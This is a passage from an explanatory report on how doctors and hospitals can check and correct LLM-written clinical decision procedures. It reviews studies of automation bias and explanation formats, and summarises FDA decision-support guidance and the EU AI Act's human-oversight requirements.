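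A corrected rule stays the same from one patient to the next, but changing one part of a system can affect the others. When Wang and colleagues gave the small Llama model Python for its arithmetic but no library of formulas, arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 91, but cases with missing values rose from 308 to 430 and extraction errors rose from 301 to 416. The Large Language Expert lets a hospital add its own rules on top of a national guideline, and Al-Dajani and colleagues warn that a local rule may unintentionally override part of the national one.

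If a rule is short, software can compare its old and new versions on every combination of findings, as it can after a guideline update. If a specialist restores the missing diabetes condition to the CT rule, the result should change for only two of the 768 hypothetical patients.

This test doesn't cover how the model reads records, so the hospital also needs to rerun the whole system on real cases. These should include cases that weren't used to design the repair, and cases the system previously got right, because the repaired fault may have been cancelling out another one. The 64-year-old man's record should stay in the collection permanently, so that the hospital will notice if a later edit brings back the same fault.

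The hospital can also apply the corrected rule to past patients. If it has saved their findings and each version of the procedure, software can list everyone who should have been recommended a CT scan but wasn't. Doctors can then contact those patients while a scan might still help.

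## Whether doctors catch errors when they can read the procedure

An error can be fixed only after someone notices it. Errors are easier to notice in a written procedure, but a busy doctor may not read it, or may read it and still miss the error.

Doctors have two chances to catch an error. A specialist can read the whole procedure before anyone uses it, and the doctor treating a patient can read that patient's trace. The two tasks need different knowledge and very different amounts of time.

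### Reading the procedure before use

Claude wrote 96 cancer rules for Gupta and colleagues. If comparing each rule with the guidelines takes five minutes, a specialist would need eight hours to check them all, which is reasonable for rules that may apply to thousands of patients.

Logic notation makes the comparison harder, because changing a single character can change who gets a scan. Most specialists have never seen the notation, and even Gupta's team missed the wrong age threshold in its own prompt.

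A plain-English version of each rule, like the ones Gupta's reviewers had, removes that obstacle, but the English may not match the code if a language model wrote both. The specialist could then approve a rule that differs from the one the computer runs. Ordinary software can prevent this by building the English from the code with fixed phrases, so that ">" always becomes "older than". The sentences will be stiff, but a doctor is much more likely to notice that "older than 60" differs from "60 and over" than to notice a missing equals sign.

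Specialists should start from the guideline and check each recommendation against the rules, because if they start from the rules, they will not see recommendations that the model left out. They will still disagree in some cases, since the clinicians who rated Gupta's rules sometimes did.

### Reading one patient's trace

For the 64-year-old man with weight loss and new diabetes, the GP has to confirm his age, two weights and a blood test. If each line links to the record, this should take about a minute. The GP needs to know the patient to do this, but doesn't have to read any logic.

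Doctors may find it harder to catch errors in longer traces. The physician who checked Color Health's cancer system had about 63 answers to read for each set of records, and changed about one in 48. Attention can easily slip when nearly every answer is right, and it may slip further as models improve and errors become rarer.

Reading also takes time that doctors may not have. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour for up to six difficult vignettes. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference works. Those with GPT-4 still took a median of 519 seconds, or almost nine minutes, per case. The others took 565 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

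Access to GPT-4 didn't clearly improve doctors' reasoning. Doctors who had it got a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who didn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Evidently doctors can fail to benefit from good advice as well as follow bad advice, so a useful trace would have to help them use the good and reject the bad.

### How doctors go about checking

For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee GPs in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. The trainees mostly checked its answers against guidelines and established reference works, and some also opened the sources it cited. Most had found invented facts or references. Fourteen stressed that the decision remained theirs, but three admitted that a model's answer had strongly influenced them.

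The trainees also said that they relied on their own knowledge to notice errors. Source links could help doctors with the age threshold in the CT rule, which anyone can look up, but would help less with deciding whether a patient's weight loss is "unexplained". Several trainees thought GPs were especially easy to influence because they often work alone, with no senior colleague to ask.

Doctors' impressions of a model are an imperfect guide to how carefully they need to check it. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked analyses of nine cases, some written by models and some by other physicians. They gave higher ratings to models that did better on medical benchmarks, but the gain in ratings shrank as benchmark scores rose. A hospital that switched from one strong model to a stronger one might therefore see little change in its doctors' trust,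 even if the number of errors changed a lot. The study did not measure how many errors the physicians found.

Designers can at least label the source of each piece of information. *DiagLink* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows whether an item came from the patient, the model, a database of linked medical facts or a physician. The physician can revise or reject any diagnosis, and the system records each change and its time. In the team's user study, the system made physicians more efficient and moderately improved their accuracy. Such labels would show a doctor reading a trace which findings a model had inferred, and those deserve the closest look.

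The most realistic test of this kind of oversight, reported in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), used patient actors. The researchers built a system, g-AMIE, on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It questioned the patient without giving medical advice, then wrote a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor saw the note beside the full conversation and could edit both the note and the message. The doctor then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

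Across 60 scenarios, the final decisions were better when g-AMIE questioned the patient than when early-career doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants did so under the same restrictions. Reviewing g-AMIE's work also took less time than doctors in an earlier study needed for a whole consultation. But a better draft leads to a better final decision even if the reviewer changes nothing, so these results don't show how many errors the reviewers caught.

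An example note from Vedadi and colleagues doesn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. The reviewing doctor could edit every part of the note, but the omission left no text on the screen to correct, as when a condition is missing from a trace.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine. Researchers measure it by planting errors in the advice and seeing who follows them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

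After statistical adjustment, the physicians who received advice with errors scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the whole drop in reasoning scores came from the three vignettes with errors, it was about 28 points on each. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course had covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so this kind of training is not enough protection.

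Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions about mammograms, some of them false. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The first ten suggestions were always right, so the radiologists learned to trust the system before it failed. Doctors would also learn to trust real software that is usually right.

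Some trials have more reassuring results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings of lung samples by pathologists with AI assistance. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 readings, and 12 of those met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 were 0.2% of all readings but 10% of the readings where the AI was wrong, so the overall harm was small mainly because the AI was rarely wrong.

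In another randomised trial, in real clinics, some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could barely distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so they probably didn't copy its assessments wholesale. But doctors who ignored everything the chatbot wrote would have produced the same result, so the trial provides little evidence about whether they could recognise its errors.

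### Whether explicit steps help or mislead

Explicit steps should help doctors catch errors when checking the steps is easier than working out the answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance in that case and can increase it otherwise. Much of the trace for the CT rule is promising by this standard, because comparing "64" with a date of birth is far easier than deciding from scratch who might have pancreatic cancer. But to check whether every disease that resembles sarcoidosis has been ruled out, the doctor has to do the diagnosis again.

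Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this directly in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was correct.

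| What the radiologist saw | Gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong | Gave the model's diagnosis when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 25.0–30.6% | 81.2–90.1% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 63.3–80.0% | 75.0–87.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | 90.8–94.0% |

For the ranked list, the table includes only the first diagnosis. Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points ahead of those without help. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists recognise errors, but the table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists repeated the model's wrong diagnoses about as often with the steps as with a single diagnosis and hardly any explanation. The clearer benefit of the steps was that radiologists accepted more of the correct diagnoses.

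Part of the advantage of the step-by-step output also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the team kept only the cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, although it remained in another analysis that adjusted for correctness. The step-by-step output was wrong in only four cases, so the 30.4% depends heavily on those four. Some radiologists may have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

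The poor result for ranked lists is relevant to systems like GuideSkill, which score several candidate diseases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth. A screen that shows five scored diagnoses could have this effect even if doctors can read the procedure behind every score.

Source links can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin diseases, first alone and then with CORA, a system that used retrieval and displayed its sources with each answer. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed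 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

Whether they changed their minds depended strongly on the sources:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians were right to give the sources some weight. CORA was correct on 92.9% of the questions where most reviewers found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up 15 of their 23 correct answers. These numbers are small, and the study did not randomly assign the supporting sources. Physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously, so the sources may not have caused all of the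 difference.

A link to a NICE recommendation could mislead a doctor in the same way. If the model misreads an old note and records weight loss that never happened, the link will still lead to a real recommendation that fits the advice. To catch the error, the doctor needs a second link from the finding to the note, and has to open it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

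None of these trials tested procedures written from guidelines. A direct test would show doctors the same planted errors in a bare recommendation, in an ordinary explanation and in a trace with links, and count how many they caught in each. It would need a realistic time limit. It would also need a low error rate, because doctors who find errors in half the cases soon become suspicious. The errors should include a condition missing from the rule. The existing evidence suggests that doctors would be good at catching a wrong age and bad at catching a missing condition, but this is still a guess.

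### Making doctors more likely to look

Warnings about particular cases can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers randomly divided 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes, and three of its recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other.

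Planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than real ones, because ChatGPT did not make them. Different models could misread an ambiguous note in the same way, and the traffic light would then be green. For a decision procedure, software could instead base some warnings on facts, such as a weight that is a year old or two notes that contradict each other.

Doctors can also write down their own view before they see the model's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its recommendation first. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) recommend that doctors always record their own judgement first and that an independent second doctor settle disagreements.

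Doctors who record a judgement first may benefit less from the procedure's suggestions. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors most before they had formed their first ideas, and very little afterwards. Physicians in the CORA study also gave up 15 correct answers even though they had recorded a judgement first. As a compromise, the doctor could check the findings first and see the procedure's conclusion only afterwards. The doctor would then get help with the record without knowing which findings the recommendation depended on.

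Amoei and colleagues also propose that hospitals measure whether doctors and models make errors on the same patients. In their invented example, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, so the second opinion catches fewer errors than it would if they were independent. Errors would overlap in this way if a doctor and a procedure relied on the same mistaken note.

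### What regulators require

In the United States, whether a doctor can check the software's reasoning helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

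- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A procedure for the NICE recommendation on CT scans could plausibly meet all four conditions. It could use a radiologist's written report, for example, but it could not analyse the scan itself. For the fourth, the FDA recommends providing several kinds of information, which a decision procedure can supply fairly easily.

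| What the FDA recommends | How a maker could supply it for the CT rule |
|---|---|
| The intended users and patients | "For GPs, to assess adults for possible pancreatic cancer" |
| The inputs and how to obtain them | Age, dated weights and the seven features |
| A plain-language account of the method, data and validation | The rule in English, how a model wrote it, and its results on test patients |
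| Relevant facts about the patient, including unknowns | "Back pain: not recorded" |

The FDA also recommends putting the most important information first, so that doctors aren't overloaded. A trace with hundreds of equally prominent lines would meet that recommendation poorly, even if it were complete.

Software for critical, urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review it. In the FDA's examples, software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can meet the condition, but software for acute back pain after an injury does not. A procedure for suspected pulmonary embolism in an emergency department would probably count as a device, however readable it was. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, many healthcare settings could qualify as time-critical.

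Procedures learned from patient cases may also have trouble meeting the FDA's expectation that the underlying medical information come from well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines, textbooks and peer-reviewed studies. A maker would need other evidence for rules that GuideSkill learned only from cases.

Software that fails any of the four conditions is still legal, but it must follow the device rules. Even when software meets all four, some doctors may never open the trace. The FDA's recommendations for the fourth condition don't include providing evidence that doctors catch errors.

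The European Union instead requires makers of high-risk AI, under Article 14 of its AI Act, to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A readable trace would help a maker meet these requirements, but would not exempt the software from the rules for medical devices.

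Most diagnostic software will fall under the duty. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most AI medical devices need this assessment, though makers can certify some lower-risk ones themselves.

The duty does not apply to these devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to move the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028, because the European Commission has proposed applying the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.
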